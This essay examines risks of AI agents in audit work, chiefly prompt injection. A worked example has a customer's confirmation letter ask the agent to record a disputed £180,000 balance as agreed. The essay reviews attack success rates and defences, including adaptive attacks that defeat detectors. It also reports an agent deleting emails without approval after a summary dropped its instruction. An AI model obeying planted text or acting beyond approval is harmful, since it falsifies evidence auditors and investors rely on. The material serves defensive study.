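Auditors often write to a client's customers to ask how much they owe. Suppose Wexcombe's ledger shows that its customer Aldersea Pumps owed £410,000 at 31 March, including the £180,000 invoice of 30 March for valves. Aldersea didn't receive the valves until 2 April, so its reply gives the balance at 31 March as £230,000. Auditors call the £180,000 difference an exception.

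But someone at Aldersea, as a favour to Wexcombe's finance director, has added a sentence below the figures. In it, they describe the difference as a matter of timing that the two companies have already settled, and ask whoever handles the letter to record the ledger balance as confirmed.

The letter goes directly to the audit firm, as it should, and the harness converts it to text. The agent queries the ledger, gets 410, and retrieves the letter. The model's input now contains the firm's instruction to report differences, the two balances and the extra sentence. The model may well still report the exception. But timing differences are common and often harmless (a payment in the post at the year end would cause one), so the model could also plausibly write "agreed, timing difference", and the extra sentence makes that more likely. If it does, the harness saves a workpaper stating that Aldersea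 confirmed £410,000.

The reviewer sees a confirmed balance and moves on, so nobody asks why the two companies' records differ or looks for other March invoices with April deliveries. Excluding VAT, this invoice overstates revenue by £150,000, a quarter of materiality, but three more like it would bring the total to the full £600,000. The separate test against delivery notes might still catch the problem, unless Wexcombe had also supplied a split-view delivery note.

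Deleting the extra sentence would also remove evidence. If a customer says goods arrived after the year end, the auditor needs to know. The agent should use the customer's explanation but decide for itself, under the firm's instructions, how to record the result.

### How often attacks succeed

Recent models resist most planted instructions, at least in tests that their developers ran or published. Anthropic's test used 1,130 attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable version, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 43.9% of the time.

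OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used to train Astra, so the model may do less well against other attackers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts Sol's failure rates at 3.77% for indirect attacks and about 0.05% for direct ones, in which the user types the instruction, and notes that these figures don't give the probability of a real breach.

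The task also matters. The table shows Anthropic's results for four models with extended reasoning switched on and no additional safeguards.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Coding | Operating a computer screen | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

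Mythos 5 was nearly the best of the four models at resisting planted instructions in coding tasks and nearly the worst in browsing tasks. Differences in the attacks probably explain some of this gap. Anthropic's coding attacker had practised on earlier models, while professional testers wrote the browsing attacks and Anthropic selected cases in which the model was sure to see them. None of these tasks closely resembles reading a client's invoices, so a firm can't treat any column as the rate for an audit.

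Success rates also rise with the number of attempts. VentureBeat (2026) reported that when the older Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. In a coding test, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

Extra attempts help an attacker most where the model already has a weakness. In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attack in 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have had one. Some scenarios were therefore much easier to attack than others, which the average success rate can hide.

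Even for a single model, the success rate of attacks depends heavily on who chose them. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan test, which used stronger attacks, the rate was 4.7% for a single attempt and 63% for 100 attempts.

A dishonest client gets some feedback on whether its planted instructions worked, because the auditor asks only about the exceptions the agent reports. With one audit a year, though, this is a slow way to refine an attack.

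### The closest evidence to an audit

No published research appears to document a planted instruction in a real audit. The closest evidence comes from a laboratory experiment on business documents.

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) asked five models to turn made-up supplier offers, shipping manifests, inspection notes and other industrial documents into structured records. The researchers planted instructions to override the task, leave something out, change a fact, alter the output format or leak information. Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded. The success rate was 57.0% for instructions in the document and 73.2% for instructions added to the end of the prompt.

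These averages are a poor guide to current models. Attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three of the five models, all small and open, and 55.8% of the time against a fourth, the ageing GPT-4o. They succeeded only 10.7% of the time against the Claude model, which the paper calls Claude 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 5 in others. Watson and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the output contained telltale text, and they did not check how accurately the models did the work without an attack.

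The models' compliance depended heavily on the type of instruction. The Claude model never obeyed instructions to override its task, but it obeyed instructions to leave something out in 5% of trials and instructions to change a fact in 45%. GPT-4o changed the fact every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a fact looks like normal work, while a request to ignore earlier instructions is obviously suspicious. Across all five models, instructions to leave something out succeeded 78% of the time in quality-control reports, where the missing item could be a defect, and 27% of the time in maintenance work orders.

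Gray Swan's scenarios for Anthropic's main test involved leaking private data, destroying files, compromising systems and making unintended payments. A low attack success rate in those scenarios is reassuring about the risk that an audit agent will send out another client's data. It is much less reassuring about the risk that the agent will accept a false correction to a delivery date, because the agent routinely reads credit notes, revised invoices and corrected statements, and the false correction would look like any other.

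## Defences against planted instructions

An audit firm can defend against planted text by inspecting the file before the model reads it, changing how the text reaches the model, limiting what the agent can do afterwards, and requiring other evidence before accepting a conclusion.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

The first check looks for hidden text and doesn't require judging what the text means. Software renders the page as an auditor would see it, runs optical character recognition on the image and compares the result with the text the converter extracted. Words that appear only in the extracted text are probably hidden.

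*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that detects hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages. The tool searches each block of extracted text for phrases that resemble entries on a short list of known planted instructions. If it finds one, it renders the smallest part of the page that should contain the block and lists the words that character recognition doesn't find in the image. It raises an alarm only where the suspicious phrase and the missing words overlap. The method doesn't depend on how someone hid the text, so it works on white letters, covered text and fonts with blank shapes.

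PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 26 test files that Murray made and in all 113 real documents he collected, most of them CVs and academic papers. On 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm across the 66 documents in the Wexcombe test would be about 6%. Poor scans would probably cause more false alarms, because character-recognition errors caused all three.

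The perfect detection score overstates how well PhantomLint works, because Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for phrases much like those on the tool's list. The list is aimed at CVs and peer review, so a hidden request to treat a balance as confirmed might not resemble anything on it. PhantomLint would also miss a delivery date changed in a split-view PDF, because the date contains no suspicious phrase that would lead the tool to compare it with the page.

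An audit firm could drop the phrase list and compare every word, but then every recognition error would raise an alarm. Comparing only the amounts, dates, names and invoice numbers would be a sensible compromise. The firm should also compare their positions, because PhantomLint looks only for missing words and could overlook a balance that the converter had moved next to the wrong customer.

PhantomLint is designed to ignore visible instructions, and it flagged none of the six documents in Murray's collection that contained them. This design reduces false alarms, but PhantomLint also misses a visible request at the foot of an invoice.

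### Giving the model a picture

The defence in *Render Before Reading*, called Pictionary, draws the text of a document or tool result in black letters on a white background and gives the model the picture. Models learn to follow instructions mainly from typed text, so they are more inclined to treat words in a picture as something to describe rather than obey. When researchers gave six models one instruction as text and a conflicting one as a picture, the models followed the text between two and 300 times as often as the picture.

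The researchers tested the defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in banking, travel and office software. They pooled attacks from two automated attackers and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the work. They counted a banking scenario as lost if any attack succeeded.

| Banking scenarios lost to at least one attack | Document as text | Document as picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |
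| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

Sending content as pictures instead of text helped three of the weaker models a great deal. The two strongest models, which an audit firm would be more likely to use, gained only about one scenario each. One attack that still worked was a plain invoice with a request at the bottom. In one scenario, human experts succeeded with it against all four models they attacked when they sent it as text, and against three of the four when they sent it as a picture. Against Claude Opus 4.7, it often succeeded where more elaborate claims of authority failed.

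Models also misread text in pictures. GPT-5.5 correctly copied 97.3% of the pictured words that contained digits, web addresses or email addresses, and Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 92.7%. Both scored 100% when given the same words as text. Many of the mistakes were in long runs of digits such as bank account numbers. In an audit, a misread invoice number could cause a false exception or, worse, a false match.

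Pictionary does not help with a scanned PDF, which is already a picture. It also draws the extracted text rather than the original page, so it would reproduce the false date from a split-view delivery note. A firm could instead give the model a picture of the original page and have code compare the figures the model reports with those in the extracted text. A person would then review any differences. This would deal with hidden text, altered text and many misread digits, though nobody appears to have tested it on audit documents.

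The protection may also weaken as developers train models to follow instructions in pictures. Training three models on harmless instructions of this kind raised the success rate of attacks through pictures by 13 to 19 percentage points.

### Marking text as data

The harness can also leave the document as text and mark it as untrusted, which is called spotlighting, or repeat the auditor's request after the document so that the model still follows it. Developers also train models to resist planted instructions.

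These defences do well against a fixed list of attacks but poorly against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested spotlighting and repeating the user's request on AgentDojo. Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks had success rates above 95% against both defences. Against a model trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested.

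An adaptive attacker tries several wordings on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best one as the starting point for the next round. A fixed test runs only one round, with wordings written for an earlier model. A defence that has learned to recognise those wordings can keep attack success near zero on the fixed test and still fail on the first new wording.

Many of the successful attacks presented the unwanted action as a prerequisite for the user's task. Repeating the user's request does little to prevent this, because the model is still pursuing that request and is only acting on a false claim about what it requires.

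Nasr and colleagues also tested four separate detectors, which did no better. An adaptive attacker got past three of them, including Meta's PromptGuard, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which an audit client could not. These tests also used models that are now old, so the figures don't give the failure rate of a current audit agent.

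Recent models are much harder to fool, but the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks remains. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind researchers then set 16 agents to attack 100 new scenarios. The agents shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario between them.

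| Scenarios the model resisted, out of 100 | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Google's strongest model scores 100%, 87% or 66% depending on who attacks it and for how long. It failed 13 scenarios in the first 150 attempts and another 21 in the next 170, so there is no sign that failures had levelled off by 320 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so a deployed system should do better.

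The test is more relevant to auditors than most because the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent booked a tutoring session. Models learn to avoid leaking passwords or deleting files, so tests that use such actions can make them look more resistant to planted text than they are. Writing "agreed" in a workpaper is also harmless in itself, so training against dangerous actions is unlikely to stop a model from doing it.

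A client can't make 320 attempts on its auditor's agent, but it could make them on its own copy of the same commercial model, although it would have to guess the firm's instructions. To avoid making that guessing easier, a query to the client should ask for the missing evidence without explaining how the agent noticed it was missing. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 100 scenarios when its reasoning was hidden from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 92 when Flash could read it.

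### Limiting what the agent can do

Even if a model obeys a planted instruction, the harness can restrict what happens next. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this approach. In more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets in the model's instructions. The only defence that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary code to search each answer for those secrets before sending it.

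CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to an agent's actions. One model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but none of the documents, and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the documents and returns the values the program needs, but it can't call any tools. Ordinary code runs the program, records where each value came from and blocks any step that would send a value somewhere it isn't allowed to go. Text in a document can't choose a tool or add a step to the program, because the first model writes the program before the second reads the document.

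*Render Before Reading* notes that designs of this kind can offer stronger guarantees, some of them provable, but take a lot of work to build and integrate. They also work less well when the right next step depends on what a document contains. If a customer's letter refers to a credit note, for instance, the agent should find it, but a program written in advance may have no step for that.

In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested defences on tasks of this type. In their benchmark, the user's request leaves out details that the agent has to find in a document, and the planted text is written to fit that document. They did not test CaMeL, but ACE and DRIFT also derive a plan from the user's request and hold the agent to it.

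| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Markers around outside text | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% |
| List of allowed tools (ToolFilter) | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| Plan made in advance (ACE) | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% |
| Plan and list of parameters (DRIFT) | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| Each action traced to its support (ARGUS) | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

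Without an attack, the agent completed two fewer of the benchmark's 40 tasks with ARGUS than with no defence, five fewer with ACE or DRIFT, and 11 fewer with ToolFilter. Under attack, it finished only about a third of its tasks with any of these defences (last column). Planted text can therefore stop the work even when it fails in its purpose, an effect that the attack success rate does not measure. In an audit, this would at least be visible as a test with items missing.

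ARGUS records everything the agent reads and does, and which item led to which, rather than fixing a plan in advance. A model labels each passage as benign or anomalous, depending on whether earlier trusted material supports it. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, such as a payment, ARGUS traces each parameter back to the passages behind it. If any of those passages is anomalous, ARGUS checks whether the benign ones alone would justify the action. It also checks that the action stays within the user's original request. ARGUS blocks an action that fails these checks and gives the agent a hint about what to verify.

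Suppose a bill contains a note that company policy requires an extra service charge. The note is anomalous and can't support a payment if the agent has never read such a policy, but it could count as support if the user's task had led the agent to the policy itself.

Weng and colleagues also had people rewrite the attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS and of why it had blocked each one. The success rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%. For attacks inside messages between agents, it rose from 2.5% to 15%, probably because such messages normally contain claims about what someone else has asked for. But the researchers scored each final version only once, and a search with hundreds of attempts might succeed considerably more often. The agent and its checks also all used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model.

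*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that confidence in defences that check actions is premature because their developers mostly tested them on fixed attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), five defences stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but four of them no longer did so once the attacks adapted. The exception was Progent, which checks every tool call against a written policy.

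### A permitted action with a false result

All these designs protect actions, and an agent that tests receivables takes very few. It reads documents, queries the ledger and saves a draft workpaper. It saves "agreed" and "exception" with the same tool and the same permission, so a policy that controls which tools run and where data goes would allow either. Code can search the workpaper for a leaked secret, but it cannot find a false "agreed" that way because a true one looks the same.

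The letter from Aldersea Pumps gives a balance of £230,000 against the ledger's £410,000 and contains a request to record the ledger balance as confirmed. Under CaMeL, this request can't make the agent email anyone or skip the next customer. But if the program uses the reading model to check whether the letter confirms the ledger balance, the model might return "yes", and the program would record that answer as designed.

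A better program asks the model only for the balance at 31 March. Code then subtracts 230 from 410 and records an exception of 180. The planted sentence would now have to make the model misreport a number printed just above it. That is harder but still possible, given how often the Claude model in the experiment on industrial documents followed instructions to change a fact. Code can reduce the risk further by checking that the number appears beside the right date in the letter.

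ARGUS might also catch the false verdict if the firm classed saving a conclusion as an action that needs support. The two balances don't justify "agreed", and nothing else in the file shows that the companies settled the difference. But the labelling model could accept the customer's explanation as ordinary evidence, which in a sense it is. Weng and colleagues tested payments, messages and similar actions, not audit conclusions.

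In one failure the researchers describe, an attacker forged an invoice so that the attacker's account was the only one in the evidence. ARGUS traced the payment to the invoice, found nothing inconsistent and allowed it. The researchers suggest signed records, checks on the issuer and comparison with other records, and auditors have long relied on the last two.

### Controls that suit an audit

A firm can give the agent read-only access to the ledger and the client's files, and let it write only to the draft workpaper for its own test. The agent doesn't need email or web search while it reads client documents. If a document is missing, the agent can enter the customer and invoice number in a form, and the harness can send a standard request. Because the form has only two fields, it leaves little room to carry another client's data.

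Each session should cover one client. The harness can log in with credentials that open only that client's files. It can also start the agent with an empty memory, because text that an agent saves from one document can influence a later task. These restrictions mainly protect confidentiality and would not have changed the verdict on the Aldersea letter.

Reading each document separately improves the accuracy of the result more. A model with no tools reads the Aldersea letter alone and returns the customer, date, balance and currency. Code then combines these values with the ledger. If the model passes on only values in fixed formats, an instruction in the letter can't affect any other customer's record. If it also passes on a summary, that summary can contain the instruction, much like the attacks in messages between agents that ARGUS was least effective against.

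The auditor still needs the customer's explanation, so the harness can copy that part of the letter word for word into the workpaper, label it as the customer's claim, and keep the exception open until an auditor has dealt with it. The agent can suggest an explanation but can't close the exception.

Of these controls, only comparison with outside evidence also works against a forgery, but its value depends on the source. Aldersea's letter came directly from a third party and still contained the planted sentence. A statement obtained from the bank could show that Aldersea later paid the £180,000, but payment in May wouldn't show whether the sale belonged in March or April. For that, the auditor could ask the haulier for its delivery record, and a director would then have to corrupt both Aldersea and the haulier to deceive the auditor.

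The table shows the defences applied to three versions of the letter: one with the sentence visible, one with the same sentence in white text, and a split-view PDF that displays a balance of £230,000 but from which the converter extracts £410,000.

| Defence | Visible sentence | White sentence | Altered balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the page with the text | Misses it | Catches it if the check covers all words | Catches it if the check covers amounts |
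| Give the model a picture of the page | May weaken it | Removes it | Removes it |
| Train the model and mark the text as data | Makes obedience less likely | Makes obedience less likely | No effect |
| Stop the letter from choosing actions (CaMeL) | Protects other data, not the verdict | Protects other data, not the verdict | No effect |
| Extract only the balance and let code compare | Records the exception if the model reads the balance correctly | Records the exception if the model reads the balance correctly | Misses it |
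| Get the haulier's record | Shows the April delivery | Shows the April delivery | Shows the April delivery |

Combining a picture of the page with a comparison in code would probably handle all three versions at modest cost. The haulier's record is the most reliable defence but also the most expensive, so a firm would probably request it only for large or suspicious items.

### When the firm finds planted text

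An auditor who finds an instruction to an AI in a client's evidence needs to do more than delete it and rerun the test. ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, allows auditors to accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. They must investigate if something suggests that a document may not be authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without telling them. Text that appears only when software reads the file is a good reason to doubt the document.

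Planted text isn't proof of fraud. Murray found a hidden instruction in an academic paper that only asked AI reviewers to use a certain phrase, so that the paper's authors could tell which reviewers had used AI. A supplier's invoice might contain text meant for a customer's payment software, and an odd font can produce strange text by accident. The auditor has to find out who wrote the instruction, whose software it was meant for and who would benefit if the agent obeyed.

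The firm should first keep the file exactly as it arrived, along with the agent's log, because a converted copy may have lost the evidence that the text was hidden. A senior member of the team should then take over from the agent. In the Aldersea case, it would be better to contact someone else at Aldersea, using details that didn't come from Wexcombe, and get the haulier's record before raising the matter with the client. Wexcombe's finance director is the obvious person to ask, but also has the most to hide.

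If the evidence then points to fraud, both ISA 240 and AS 2401, the PCAOB's standard, require the auditor to tell an appropriate level of management. If senior management may be involved, the auditor must tell the audit committee or its equivalent. In Britain the firm should talk to its money-laundering reporting officer first, because the law may require a report to the authorities and restrict what the firm can tell the client.

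The auditor also has to reconsider evidence that looked fine before. If the finance director arranged for the sentence to be in Aldersea's letter, the director's other explanations are less reliable, and people should reread the documents that the agent cleared based on those explanations. They should start with March invoices with April deliveries, then check confirmations from earlier years for similar wording.

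## Evidence cut off without notice

Silent truncation occurs when the firm's own software leaves out part of the agent's input without warning either the model or the auditor. It differs from a planted instruction, which adds material that shouldn't be there.

Suppose the audit manager asks the agent to check all 1,240 of Wexcombe's open invoices for duplicates and odd dates. Each row of the ledger listing is about 120 characters long, so the full listing is about 148,800 characters. If the harness cuts every tool result at 20,000 characters, the model gets only 166 complete invoices, worth about £2.5m of the £18.6m total at the average value. The agent finds nothing wrong in them and writes "no exceptions found", which the reviewer will take to cover all the invoices even though the agent saw only 13% of them.

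A random sample of 71 invoices would give a 95% chance of catching £600,000 of false invoices. The 166 examined here may not, despite the larger number, because they weren't chosen at random. If the ledger lists invoices by date, the model receives only the oldest, and the cut removes all the invoices from the last days of March, which are the most likely to belong in the next financial year.

### Where evidence goes missing

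An invoice passes through several programs between the client's folder and the workpaper, and each can lose part of it. Some current products warn when this happens. Anthropic's *Context windows* and a programming reference from OpenAI describe what happens when a request is too long for the model. Two third-party guides, NUILab's *Claude Code token & thinking limits* and Xpoz's *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code*, describe how Anthropic's coding agent caps results from external tools.

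| Where | What happens | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| File import | Claude takes at most 600 images or PDF pages per request (100 for models with a smaller window) | Anthropic publishes the limit, but the firm's harness has to split a longer file |
| Retrieval | A search returns the passages that match best, perhaps the top ten | Usually none, since the search has worked as designed |
| Tool results | Claude Code accepts 25,000 tokens by default | An error tells the agent to use pages, filters or limits |
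| Context window | Claude's programming interface rejects an input that is too long, as OpenAI's does by default | An error goes to the harness |
| Context window with OpenAI's "auto" setting | The oldest items in the conversation disappear | The request succeeds |
| Summary of earlier steps | A model replaces the history with a shorter version | The summary doesn't show what it left out |
| Hand-off between agents | One agent reports its findings to another | None, unless the harness demands a count |
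| Output length | Claude's newer models write at most 128,000 tokens per response | A code tells the harness why the text stopped |

A warning to the harness may not reach the auditor. According to Anthropic, when a request is too long, Claude Code retries with a smaller allowance for the answer, and if that can't work, it summarises the conversation and continues. This is sensible in a coding tool, but it replaces an error that somebody could have investigated with a shorter answer or a summary. Chat websites such as Claude's can also drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive, so an auditor who pastes documents into a chat may not get the protection the programming interface provides.

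Providers have become better at reporting overflow. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, from 2025, says that from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards the interface returned an error "rather than silently truncating the context". OpenAI's "auto" setting still drops the oldest items, which may be the worst to lose because the manager's request and the year end usually come first. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that the setting began truncating at about 75,000 tokens, far below the models' limits. The user wasn't sure whether the documentation or their own code was at fault.

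Claude Code returns an error when a tool result is too long, which is more useful than a partial list. Wexcombe's invoices come to about 50,000 tokens, twice the default cap, so the agent would get an error and no invoices, and could hardly mistake that for the full population. Other products save a long result to a file, which can also fail. In *MCP file-read tool endlessly chains temp files for large outputs*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a reply acknowledged that output above 100,000 characters went to a file that the agent's own reader couldn't open.

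Retrieval loses evidence less obviously, by limiting how many passages the model sees. Suppose 14 of Wexcombe's sales contracts let the customer return unsold valves, and the agent searches for such clauses with a tool that returns ten passages. The model reads at most ten of the clauses and cannot know about the rest. Retrieval suits a question with a single answer, such as when a particular customer's contract ends. To find every contract that allows returns, the harness should open each contract in turn and ask the model whether it allows them.

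Page and output limits are easier to plan for. An invoice and a delivery note for each of the 1,240 sales would fill at least 2,480 pages. A harness using Claude would have to split them over at least five requests, and a mistake in the splitting could skip a file. A workpaper with 120 tokens per invoice would need about 149,000 tokens. With an output limit of 128,000 tokens, the last 170 or so invoices would be missing from the workpaper, and probably more, because the model's reasoning counts towards the same limit.

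### Summaries of earlier steps

An agent that works for hours fills its context window with its own history. The harness then usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and Anthropic offers it in its API.

Audit evidence is poorly suited to summarising. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression first discards specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summary length hardly depended on history length in four models, so a longer history loses a larger share of its detail. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the agent can't spot the errors afterwards if it can see only the summary.

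Summaries do less damage when the agent can look things up again. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed whether the harness summarised after 160,000 tokens or 380,000, probably because the agents' work was in files they could reopen. But the program-building task had three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet, and these appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted two, although the harness's prompt included an instruction to keep any constraints. Models varied a lot, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.7.

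Salle and colleagues also found that, in real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Many of an audit manager's instructions are about how to work, such as to treat a missing delivery note as an exception or not to accept the client's own spreadsheet as proof of delivery.

Losing such an instruction can change what the agent does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the number fell to 13.

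In wider tests, most of them with open models, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Keeping the instructions in a separate list and adding it to each summary raised that share above 90%. An audit firm can do this easily, because it wrote the instructions for the test and the harness can paste them into each summary word for word. The 13 remaining sessions suggest that this won't completely restore the agent's earlier behaviour.

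The harness can't restore evidence that nobody saved. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a GPT-5 agent that used summaries scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input. Checking 1,240 invoices for duplicates is the same kind of task, because any two lines could match.

### A third of the results cut, in a nearly empty window

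Agents also lose evidence when they divide the work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that starts each sub-agent with an empty history and doesn't save its messages. Suppose an audit harness splits Wexcombe's invoices among eight sub-agents, 155 each. If one reaches its step limit after 90 invoices and reports nothing, the main agent receives no exceptions from it, just as it would if all 155 were fine.

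*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured the loss of evidence without notice in an agent that diagnoses computer faults from Linux kernel traces, which are detailed logs of operating-system activity. Of 554 sub-agents, 98 passed nothing on, and the next stage treated the missing output as a search that had found nothing. About half of the 554 had stopped at exactly their step limit.

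The researchers found a larger loss in the tool results. Over 720 runs, the tools returned 11,189 results. The harness passed the model only the first 6,000 characters of each, which cut 3,827 of them (34%) short. The model had plenty of room for more, since the longest input in any run took up 5.75% of its 400,000-token window.

The results were in JSON, a text format made up of named fields, here always in the same order. A cut at a fixed length therefore removed the later fields first. Across 742 cut results, one list reached the model 4.7% of the time and another reached it 99.3% of the time. Every cut also broke the JSON. The equivalent at Wexcombe would be a query that returns customers first and invoices second, so the model would nearly always see who the customers are but rarely see what they owe.

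The agent's accuracy followed the same pattern. It identified the faulty process in 40 to 55 of 60 cases when that process appeared in the list that was kept, and in 0 to 24 of 60 when it appeared only in the list that was cut off. These figures can't show what caused the difference, because the two groups involved different types of fault and the researchers had added two new analysis tools when they fixed the truncation.

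They therefore tested one defect at a time by putting it back into the repaired harness, keeping the model, tools and recordings the same. The table gives medians per run for faults caused by a process that started during the recording.

| Harness | Correct answers | Tool calls | Results cut | Findings per computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Long results cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 0.34 |
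| Long results cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 0.31 |
| Fields in reverse order, nothing cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 0.61 |

Cutting the results raised the number of tool calls by 28%, or by 43% with the fields reversed, and roughly doubled the number of computations the agent ran, but it didn't make the answers worse. Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because it removed the responsible process from every listing. But that process was the busiest in the recording, so it appeared near the top of every table the agent sorted for itself. They concluded that a cut adds work when the agent has another way to find the answer, and lowers accuracy only when it doesn't.

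They then replayed a recording from a production system, in which the service at fault was one of five similar ones and didn't stand out. The listing was 33,370 characters long, and the cut removed all 128 records in the list that held the evidence. The agent named the right service in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of five with the cut. Eleven runs are too few to show much about accuracy. If the cut made no difference, all three correct answers would still fall among the repaired runs about 12% of the time.

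The study covers one harness, one model and one kind of data, and it leaves open whether the cuts caused the drop in accuracy. The loss of data is certain, because the researchers recorded both the full results and the text that reached the model. When they replayed 864 results, every result above the limit came out broken under the original cut, and none did when the harness cut only between records.

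How much truncation matters in an audit will depend on how often the agent can find the missing evidence elsewhere. A £2m invoice would show up in the customer's balance, in the month's revenue and in any list sorted by amount. A false £12,000 invoice to a regular customer wouldn't stand out in any of them, so if its row is missing, the agent probably won't find it.

Other software cuts results similarly. Of the seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues examined, langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters of tool output, enough for four of Wexcombe's invoices. Smolagents deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Three frameworks don't cut tool results at all, so the context window sets the limit. The researchers found only one component, for command-line output, that cuts by whole lines and adds a notice.

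A firm could easily overlook such a defect, because the cut takes almost no time and the window looks empty. A written procedure can also hide it. In the study, the agent reached the same verdict with a procedure as without one, but used only 35% of the tokens because it needed fewer results. Audit agents normally follow a written procedure, so a firm might see them perform well on familiar tests and discover the problem only on an unusual one.

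### Evidence that arrives but goes unused

Sometimes the text reaches the model and the answer is still wrong. The workpaper looks the same as when text was cut off, but the remedy is different. Raising a limit restores lost text, but it may make the model use the rest less well. Anthropic warns that accuracy falls as the input grows ("context rot"). The harness's log can show which problem occurred if it records both what the tool returned and what the model received.

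Models are especially unreliable when they have to gather every item from a long text. The Counting-Stars benchmark tests this by scattering numbers through a document and having the model list them all. In *You don't need long context* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the right list 65.1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.6%. Both reached 81.2% when they read selected parts of the document instead of the whole. Even then, nearly one list in five contained a mistake, though both models have successors that may do better.

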